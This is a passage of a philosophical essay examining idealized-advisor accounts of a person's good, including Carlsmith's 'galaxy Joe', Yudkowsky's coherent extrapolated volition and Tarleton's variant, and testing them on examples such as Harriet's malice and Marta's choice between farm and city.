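This does not deal with an advisor who pictures the life correctly and still thinks little of it. Someone who has spent years with great music may know exactly how much a child enjoys a jingle and still think the enjoyment hardly worth having. In the example, such an advisor would give the actual self's life −5 instead of 10 without any double counting, so consistency alone does not settle whose scale the AI should use.

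Another participant in the discussion thought that an advisor who had known such heights would not recommend death, but would want to raise the actual self to his own level. The participant argued that this must be possible because some process had already produced the advisor. That may be sensible advice if a very powerful AI is available to carry it out, but it is no use to Lonnie in his hotel room. It would also help the actual self only by making him much more like the advisor.

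### An advisor the size of a galaxy

An advisor can also wish the actual self only good and still be impossible to understand. Carlsmith thinks philosophers mention full information too casually, as though a few modest changes could give it to an ordinary person. He thinks anyone who had it would be more like a god. To illustrate this, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

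Galaxy Joe describes his ideal world. Light bounces in enormously complex patterns off tiny, mirror-like machines, which compute something that ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says that what they compute is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it is probably not conscious. Joe can create this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but galaxy Joe solemnly warns him that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake.

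Joe knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he had gone through the same changes, but this does not tell him whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has lost his way. Carlsmith does not think it matters much whether galaxy Joe is strictly the same person, since psychological continuity may be enough for a theory of this kind. Joe still has to decide whether to trust the process that would turn him into galaxy Joe.

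Carlsmith then asks what an ant would value if it had full information. We could give an ant memory, language and understanding until it knew everything, but almost all of the resulting mind would come from what we had added. Nobody deciding whether to put down an old dog thinks of asking what the dog would want if it were superintelligent. Carlsmith asks what makes human beings different. Part of the answer is surely that people, unlike ants, already wonder what they would want if they knew more, and often find out. This gives people a reason to consult someone who knows rather more than they do, but a weaker reason to consult galaxy Joe, who may be as far from Joe as Joe is from an ant.

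Reading a single book might change an advisor so much that it no longer speaks for the person. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods and no obvious errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too now sees it as something like brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. A machine that produces bliss raises the same difficulty. People who spend time in it come to regard it as the highest good, and it affects their brains in much the same way as travel, good food or love, but more strongly.

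Carlsmith considers a test for telling persuasion from manipulation. Under this test, we should trust an influence less if it would have worked whatever its content, as with a speaker who could convince his audience of anything. The test does not flag the novel, which may work only because of its content. It also counts against some attachments that nobody wants to give up, since people who love their home town would probably have loved another if they had grown up there.

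Railton's conditions seem to require an advisor who knows what it is like to read the novel and use the machine. He could say that she would also know every reply to the novel and remember having been an altruist. This might restore her altruism, but nothing in the conditions guarantees it. Thin conditions are therefore not automatically safe, because they stop a theorist from writing new ends into the advisor but don't stop experience from giving her new ones. The altruist may more easily recognize herself in an advisor who became kinder because the altruist had always hoped to be kinder than in one who shares her upbringing and has read everything.

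A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that his friend could reject that self. This is good advice for someone who uses imaginary advisors to help him think. But a theorist who says that the advisor's wishes make things good for someone cannot give the same reply, and must build some protection against such an advisor into the theory.

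### Asking only about the actual self's life

Railton's account already handles differences in taste and ability well, because the advisor considers what he would want if he were about to take the actual self's place. An advisor who is about to become someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the pie, so the comparison in Rosati's example is unfair to Railton. The same condition prevents an advisor who loves mathematics from recommending it to a labourer who would get nothing from it.

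It works less well when the advisor has acquired a moral concern. The blunt woman's advisor knows that if she took the woman's place, she would no longer feel the friends' discomfort. She may still want to treat them gently, as a father who is losing his memory still wants someone to look after the children he will soon not recognize. Gentleness has become an ideal for her, like Gibbard's wish not to be cruel, rather than a taste, like his dislike of spinach. Similarly, galaxy Joe may want Joe to spend his life building mirrors that will never mean anything to him.

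A theorist could tell the advisor to ignore every concern that the actual self does not share. The advisor would then predict how different choices would serve the actual self's concerns, without adding desires of her own. That protects the blunt woman, but it gives up much of what Railton hoped to gain from the advisor. The fool who could come to love reflection, for example, would get no advice to try it.

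### Keeping the advisor close

Yudkowsky's measure of distance suggests a second protection, which is to give more weight to an advisor whose views the actual self could easily come to understand. Carlsmith describes such an advisor, a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and replay history with changes. The ghost has unlimited patience but is not much cleverer than Carlsmith, cannot alter itself, and understands only what he could understand. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, use any technology, and build a whole civilization. As the ghosts become harder to understand, he starts to lose confidence in their values, although he still wishes them well.

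A commenter on the essay proposed reaching distant advisors by small steps, with the advisor at each step approving the next. This is better than trusting any advisor who approves of himself, because the actual person has to approve the first step. But the person might still not approve of the final advisor. If each step has a 5 percent chance of going wrong by the original person's standards, independently of the others, the chance that twenty steps all go right is about 36 percent. The commenter thought the method would soon lose its value, once it had fixed the most obvious and urgent mistakes, and that even the simplest steps involve value judgments.

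It is also unclear how to measure the distance between the person and the advisor. Learning all of geology may leave an advisor's ends unchanged, while reading a single novel may change them. A limit on the number of new facts would therefore exclude harmless knowledge and might still allow the novel. A limit on how far the advisor's ends may change would prevent the novel from changing the altruist's ends, but it would also prevent the island from changing the prejudiced man's.

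### Requiring that the person could come to agree

The remaining protection is to count an advisor's wish only if the actual self, on hearing it, could come to agree with it from her present outlook. Rosati and Shemmer both defend versions of this. Rosati requires only that the person would care about the wish. Shemmer's version is stricter and requires that her own ends justify it. The filmgoer would presumably care, on a calm evening, that he would leave the Bond film wishing he had seen a drama. So Rosati can accept that the drama is better for him, but Shemmer cannot.

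Hawkins looks for the person's response at the time when she has the good. In Hawkins's example, Samia writes for a newspaper only to make a living. Writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems to her to have no value. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself. Hawkins concludes that something can be intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, has a lasting positive attitude towards it, or would respond positively if she were aware of it. This condition applies only to goods that a person already has. A person's best choice may involve great changes in herself, and she may be unable to see anything good in it beforehand, so Hawkins does not require possible goods to motivate her now.

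On this view, giving up his hatred could be the prejudiced man's best choice even if nobody can persuade him of it today, provided he would respond well to the life that followed. But on its own, Hawkins's condition is a weak protection against advisors whose values have gone wrong. If someone altered a man to love eating bricks, he would respond to bricks with delight. Hawkins offers this only as a necessary condition for a good, so a theorist would still have to say which changes a person should make.

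We could require agreement both before and after the new experience. The man who has never tasted pineapple would pass, and so would most people considering a new hobby. The altruist would accept the novel's message only after reading it, so she would be safe from an egoist advisor. The man on the island would respect gay people only after living with one, so this rule implies that he would not be better off without his hatred. His case has the same form as the altruist's, so a theorist who wants to treat them differently cannot do so by pointing to when they agree. Real prejudice usually depends on some false beliefs, such as the man's belief that gay people who say they are content with their lives are lying, and a theorist can correct those without changing his ends. But Shemmer stipulated that the man's hatred was not only a matter of belief, and any that remained without the false beliefs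 would have the same protection as the altruist's concern for others.

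## Becoming who one wishes to be and growing up with others

A theorist could distinguish the prejudiced man from the altruist by asking what kind of person each wants to be. The altruist wants to keep caring about other people, so an advisor who had become more like her ideal would not want her to accept the novel's egoism. The man on the island may privately wish he did not hate gay people. If so, an advisor who had become the person he wishes to be would no longer hate them, and the man would have less reason to call that advisor insane. If he has no such wish, the condition protects his hatred as well as her altruism.

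Yudkowsky used "human" for what we are and "humane" for what, being human, we wish we were. He thought that everyone has parts they would change if they could, and that a person's volition should express this aspiration. His only other condition that changes people on purpose is growing up further together, which relies on the people around someone as well as on her own ideals. Sobel's ice cream test does not support either change for its own sake, so each needs another defence.

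### Ideals and present motives

The best defence of the character condition starts from Rosati's complaint that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motivational system, meaning everything that motivates her now. Suppose a teacher loses her temper with slow pupils and wishes she were patient. If her advisor worked only from her irritation, her liking for quick pupils and her wish to get home on time, he might want her to move to a more selective school. But she wanted to know whether to become patient, and this advisor has treated her temper as fixed.

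In a master's thesis from 1997, Beaulieu answers that personal ideals are part of a person's present motives. The teacher's wish to be patient already makes her ashamed after she has shouted, and it may have led her to ask a calmer colleague for advice. A fully informed advisor would know this and take it into account. Railton's wording helps Beaulieu because his advisor considers what he would want his actual self to want, and so can recommend changes in the teacher's desires as well as in her job.

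Beaulieu's reply shows that a thin advisor can have a view about what kind of person to be. But the advisor weighs that ideal against the teacher's other desires and how hard it would be to pursue. If becoming patient would take her ten years of miserable effort, the advisor may still want her to change schools. A thick advisor who is already patient may see no reason for her to leave.

Beaulieu's reply would not apply to an ideal that leaves the teacher unmoved. The teacher might agree that patience is admirable without wishing to be patient herself. But the thick condition would not apply either, since it begins from who she wishes to be.

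Beaulieu also addresses Rosati's worry that full information might change a person's motives, and that the judgments of her informed self would then have no authority for her. He argues that the changes are beneficial. Whether they are depends on what makes a change beneficial. If it is enough that the fully informed self welcomes the change, the altruist benefits from becoming an egoist, because she is glad of it afterwards. If her present ideals have to favour the change, she does not benefit, but then the theorist is using her ideals to decide which effects of information to accept, and this adds something to the thin account.

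### Ideals that nobody has tried

People often form ideals without knowing what it would be like to live by them. The post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* describes a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Knowing their ideologies, we could predict very little about how kindly they treat their neighbours, more about how they vote and give to charity, and most about how they would redesign the universe. The post explains that reality and dealings with other people do not temper ideals about the universe as a whole. Each of the four imagines a paradise that would be hell for the others, and quite possibly for the person imagining it.

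Ideals of character can also be bad for the people who hold them. A man who admires people who need nobody may picture himself living calmly alone in a mountain hut. An advisor who had become this self-sufficient would not feel lonely there and might want the man to move in, but the actual man would be lonely. A thin advisor who knew this could conclude that the ideal was bad for him. A thick advisor would find it harder to conclude this about any of the man's ideals, because he has already adopted them.

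In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky suggested how an AI could deal with untested ideals. It would model a fundamentalist as expecting whatever the AI expects to happen under each course of action, rather than telling him that God does not exist and modeling the argument that followed. Yudkowsky thought this would mostly remove abstract thinking, except about situations someone would actually live through. In the hut example, the man would have to still admire solitude given an accurate forecast of his evenings there.

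This would make the character condition safer, but the improvement comes from information, which the thin conditions already include. Asked whether this had always been the plan, Yudkowsky said that he had not explicitly formulated the issue at the time and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

### Harriet and her malice

Even a well-informed ideal can conflict with a person's other desires, and the theorist has to say why the ideal should take priority. Harriet, for example, wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she did not want this. People who idealize usually imagine an improved Harriet who has lost her malice and kept her wish to be rid of it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks why the wish should take priority when both are her desires. Lewis gave second-order desires priority by definition, which does not explain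 why they should have it.

Harriet's wish is about her malice, while her malice is about her co-worker. This might suggest that she has judged her malice and found it wanting, but the same reasoning applies to a soldier who pities his prisoners and wishes he were harder. Becoming who he wishes to be would mean losing his pity. Yudkowsky allows for people who would not want to want something if they knew more, which helps if the soldier's admiration for hardness depends on false beliefs about the prisoners. If it does not, a theorist who thinks the pity is the better part of him cannot rely on second-order desires to protect it.

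Wishing to be rid of a desire is also different from wishing that it go unsatisfied. Nobody wants an itch, but someone who has one is usually better off scratching it. Harriet may wish to lose her malice because it exhausts her, and still be delighted if her co-worker were fired. Or she may want her co-worker to be safe from harm, or want her malice not to count in determining what is good for her. In all three cases she could say, "I wish I didn't feel this way", but only in the last does she reject her malice as a basis for her own good.

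Yudkowsky requires that a person's volition include only the desires she would want it to include. This fits Harriet's case better than the character condition does, because whether her malice counts depends directly on whether she would want it to. The theorist also would not have to treat every unwelcome desire like malice. But the requirement gives Harriet's second-order desires even more power, since they now determine which of her other desires matter.

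People can also have desires about their second-order desires. Harriet might come to suspect that her wish to be kind is only a fear of disapproval, and wish that she cared less about being nice. If higher desires always take precedence, this new wish overrides the old one, and nothing is left to count against her malice. We could go by the highest desire she has now, but then the answer would depend on how long she had happened to think about herself.

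The post about coherence proposes a test for heroin addicts that does not simply follow their second-order desires. We could imagine a person without the craving but otherwise almost unchanged, and ask whether she would look back on the change as an improvement. We could also ask whether a past version of her would have wanted the craving removed. Removing Harriet's malice easily passes the first part, since she would probably be glad to have lost it. But if we removed her wish to be kind instead, a cheerfully malicious Harriet might be just as glad to have lost her guilt.

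Harriet's past self may not help either. Most addicts can remember a time before the craving, but she may have been spiteful since childhood. Past selves also object to harmless changes, as when an eighteen-year-old dreads becoming the contented accountant she will be at forty. The author also objects that heroin creates a desire out of proportion to its positive effects. Checking for this disproportion may be the most useful of these tests, but it requires a standard for what counts as a positive effect.

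The safest conclusion about Harriet is that her wish counts because she cares about it, and that it can prevail if she cares about it more than about seeing her co-worker suffer. A thin advisor can accept this. A theorist who wants the wish to prevail even when she cares about it less needs grounds other than the structure of her desires.

### Who chooses the improvement

A theorist who decides that a person's ideals should shape her advisor still needs a way to choose which ideals to use and to settle conflicts among them. If, as Carlsmith thinks, the facts alone do not determine a method, the theorist has to choose one based on either the person's present attitudes or her improved ones.

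Her present attitudes have the advantage of being hers. But she may be unsure which method to use. If she is sure, a theorist who lets her present attitudes determine the method cannot say she has chosen badly.

People do not normally treat their methods as beyond criticism. Carlsmith points out that you may turn against a method you endorse if you learn that it would lead you to give up something you cherish. For instance, a woman who admires consistency might think that she should drop any attachment she cannot justify by a general principle, then learn that this would lead her to stop visiting an aunt who no longer recognizes her. She can conclude that her admiration for consistency went too far and keep up the visits. This is a sensible way to correct an ideal, but she could not do it if her earlier approval had already fixed the method.

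An accurate forecast that the woman would be content without the visits would not settle whether she should want that contentment. Carlsmith says that even with full information about where a process of self-improvement would lead, he could well imagine worrying that it was the wrong path.

A theorist who says that the person would choose a better method if she were wiser has to say which method would make her wiser. It would be circular to answer that it is the one she would choose if she were wiser. Carlsmith compares this to defining the best voting procedure as the one that the best voting procedure would select.

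We could avoid the circle by requiring only that the person would choose the method after going through it. This test excludes a method only in unusual cases, for example if the method teaches people that nobody should go through it. The man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of his brainwashing, just as a strict convent may produce nuns who are grateful for its discipline.

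Yudkowsky's procedure avoids the circle by starting from the actual person and letting each slightly wiser version define wisdom for the next. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay who favours similarly small steps pointed out that a human being is not a single coherent entity, so different ways of idealizing one could shift the balance between conflicting desires. This is easier to see in groups, where an early reform can change who holds power.

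The order of small steps might decide which side of Harriet prevails. If we first gave her more self-control, her wish to be kind would probably prevail, since she already uses self-control to restrain her malice. If we first relieved her fear of what people think, her malice might prevail instead. Both changes sound like improvements, and after either one, Harriet could approve every later step.

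Another option is to require present and improved attitudes to agree. A commenter on the post about coherence proposed that an AI acting for one or more people should act only on what their current minds and their extrapolated ideal minds have in common. The AI then would not satisfy Harriet's malice, which her improved mind would not share, or impose ends that her present mind could not recognize. The commenter included the present mind because the AI might get the ideal one wrong, or people might be unable to tell whether it had. That is a good reason for a powerful AI to be careful, but the proposal fails as an account of what is good for the man who has never tasted pineapple, since he has no present wish for it.

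### Checking every step

Carlsmith describes trying to find a compromise between present and improved attitudes. At each step of an imagined process of reflection, he can add another process to check that the step is not a mistake, but the steps of that process could be mistakes too. He imagines an army of copies of himself who cannot move until their supervisors arrive to approve, while the supervisors wait for their own supervisors. He could declare that one process needs no check, but he wonders whether he would still trust it after more thought.

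Someone who uses an advisor as evidence can stop checking when further checks are unlikely to change the result, as an engineer does when inspecting a bridge. Carlsmith's difficulty arises for a theorist who holds that the process makes things valuable. He says it is not about finding a process worth trusting more than his current self. If the tenth round of checking would approve a life and the eleventh would reject it, the theorist has to say which round counts, with no independent truth about the life for the rounds to approach.

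A reader of the essay suggested a safeguard against ideas that corrupt whoever thinks about them. Many explorer copies would enter a locked room and follow a risky line of thought, and a supervisor copy would read their conclusion only if every explorer passed a lie-detector test while saying they had met no such danger. The test would catch explorers who knew they had gone wrong, but not those whom the idea had sincerely persuaded, like the altruist who regards the egoist novel as a revelation, because they would believe what they said.

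Carlsmith thinks the regress comes partly from always looking to some other self for the answer. Suppose what is good is whatever you would believe to be good if you had full information. Once you have full information, you ask whether pleasure is good. By the definition, that depends on whether you believe it is good, which is what you were trying to decide. You can end the regress only by making up your mind, and then you are no longer trying to match anyone's opinion.

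Similarly, the character condition assumes that there is already a person whom the actual self wishes to be. Carlsmith compares this to hoping that a seed has already determined the tree. This assumption may hold for the teacher who wants to be patient, but someone who has not decided whether she wants to be ambitious or easy-going has no settled wish for an AI to extrapolate. An AI might predict what she would decide after fifty years, but Carlsmith thinks she would be free to reject the person it described.

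Another commenter objected that nobody chooses advisors from a neutral position, because the self that chooses is a product of circumstances, and "you just kinda get the ghosts you get." Carlsmith replied that he had not meant to solve the problem of divergence, and that taking responsibility for a decision is still different from expecting some set of advisors to have settled it already. Responsibility matters because a choice the actual woman makes is hers even if its causes were accidental, without the further connection to her that a choice by one of her many possible improved versions would need.

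### Whose company

An extrapolated person who grows up further with others would be less isolated than one who developed alone in Yudkowsky's padded cell, but we need to know who the others are. Marta is deciding whether to take over her parents' farm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her taste for city life is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that she would prefer the farm below 0.5 and the city above it. Suppose also that after a person grows up further in a group, her new taste is a weighted average of her original taste (30 percent) and the group's average taste (70 percent).

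| Marta's company | Average taste for city life | Marta's resulting taste | What this advisor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 | The farm |
| Her village | 0.30 | 0.33 | The farm |
| All of humankind | 0.50 | 0.47 | The farm |
| Her friends at university | 0.80 | 0.68 | The city |

Among her university friends, Marta would come to prefer the city even if her original taste for it had been 0, since 70 percent of 0.8 is already 0.56. Her original taste would therefore not affect the advice. Two people with original tastes of 0 and 1 would end up only 0.3 apart after growing up in the same group. So a shared upbringing can make people agree by giving each of them less influence over their own answer.

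People who grow up together inform one another as well as drifting towards an average. Marta's friends may tell her what city rents are like, or point out that she talks about the farm only when she is homesick. A thin advisor already has this information, so the shared upbringing adds only influences such as affection, imitation and the wish to fit in.

A shared upbringing may also change what people do more than what they want. A commenter on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* said that social reality makes behaviour converge quickly, while values converge much more slowly and with less control. If so, Marta might learn to praise city life among her friends and still miss the farm. The post itself argues that adding "had grown up farther together" only hides how widely people's ideals differ.

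Carlsmith trusts his ghostly advisor partly because it is alone and so seems more like himself. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai asked whether an idealized self should live in a world where people still use morality to cooperate, attack rivals and gain status by displaying virtue. Carlsmith answered that this is up to the person being idealized. He usually imagines his ghost outside society, where it does little signalling, though it starts with values he formed inside society.

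Dai then asked about the desire for status, which the ghost would inherit. Carlsmith said that the ghost would at first care about status as much as he does, but could not win the ordinary kind for itself, and that stepping back to look at the whole world tends to make it care less about what happens to Joe in particular. So solitude itself affects what a person wants, although the first row of Marta's table assumes that it does not. Years alone might weaken her wish to impress her friends and perhaps also her wish to be near her family. Dai was not persuaded that he should idealize himself as Carlsmith does, and remained unsure what an idealized self should do about status.

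How reasonable the condition is depends on the actual self's age. A six-year-old has few settled views about how to live, so her adult wishes will depend heavily on who brings her up, and her parents cannot avoid influencing them. Asking what she would want after growing up further is close to what any careful parent asks. Marta's upbringing, by contrast, has already given her a taste for the farm, and an advisor who has grown up for another thirty years among other people might tell her more about those people than about herself.

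### Who keeps out bad influences

If the extrapolation leaves out some social influences, as Yudkowsky allowed, someone has to decide which. If Marta's present self decides, she may exclude her university friends because she fears they would corrupt her, and the advisor will then want her to stay on the farm. If a Marta who has already spent thirty years among them decides, she will want to keep them and may regard her village as the bad influence. This is the same difficulty as before about who chooses the improvement, since any group in the table could produce a Marta who approves of it.

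We could instead choose the influences that make Marta kinder. If she wants to be kinder, the character condition already covers this. Otherwise, the theorist has added kindness as a value and has to argue that it would be good for her, which the appeal to her company was supposed to help show.

A commenter on the post about coherence mocked the temptation to fill in this condition with one's own opinions. He wrote sarcastically that people disagree with his ideology only because they grew up in deprived or abusive environments, have not absorbed the necessary mathematics, or have not rooted out their contradictions, so they will of course get over it when someone extrapolates their wishes. A theorist who loves cities can make the same mistake with Marta by supposing that a better upbringing would have given her a wider outlook.

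Another commenter on the post suggested extrapolating each community separately. That would at least keep Marta among people whose way of life she shares. But she belongs to both a village and a circle of university friends, and somebody would have to choose between them or combine them. The commenter also paraphrased an objection that such a plan permanently fixes the division into communities, even if people later learned something that would make them flee from it in horror.

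### Extrapolating people separately or together

Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considers what goals to give a very intelligent machine. crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser quote a variant from it in which an AI extrapolates each person's preferences separately, "by factual correction and reflection". The extrapolated people negotiate over what the AI should do only after this is finished.

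Extrapolating people individually before they bargain keeps what Marta wants separate from what she gets. Suppose she would still want the farm after learning the facts and reflecting, but her extrapolated neighbours would want the land for a reservoir. She might agree to give it up in return for a farm elsewhere, and we could see what she had conceded and what she received for it. If Marta and her neighbours grew up together first, she might come to want the reservoir herself. Nobody would then need to compensate her, and the result would not show whether her neighbours had convinced her or worn her down.

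The distinction matters less if we only need to know what an AI should do for everyone. Yudkowsky's measure of agreement depends on how strongly people hold their wishes, so a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humankind might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent. Other people's wishes may outweigh Marta's under any method of combining them. But a theory of her own good has to identify what would be best for her before anyone asks her to compromise, and Tarleton's variant provides an answer.

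A person who is extrapolated separately can still know about other people. Marta can learn exactly how her parents would feel if she sold the farm, and her concern for them can affect her choice. But some wishes depend on what others end up wanting. Suppose Marta wants to live wherever her sister would be happiest, and her sister wants to live wherever Marta would be happiest. If an AI extrapolated each of them alone, neither could name a place until the other had. They would need to talk, and the conversation might change how much each cared about where she lived. For people with close ties, negotiation will sometimes have to begin before extrapolation is finished.

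Another commenter on the post thought agreement would be easier if extrapolation came first, because people have tended to cooperate more over time and would look for a compromise. A reply pointed out that an extrapolation is an algorithm and does not automatically continue historical trends. Even if the commenter is right about cooperation, that is no reason to expect each person's own wishes to be definite. crazy88 and Muehlhauser note that the standard objections to advisor theories also apply to Tarleton's variant, because it has to finish extrapolating each individual before anyone can negotiate.

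Their parliament of simulated selves could include the influence of other people without letting any single group determine Marta's answer, if its members were versions of Marta who had grown up further in different groups. The village Marta and the university Marta would still disagree about the farm, but both might want her to try a year in the city before her parents retire, so that the actual Marta could find out how she responds.
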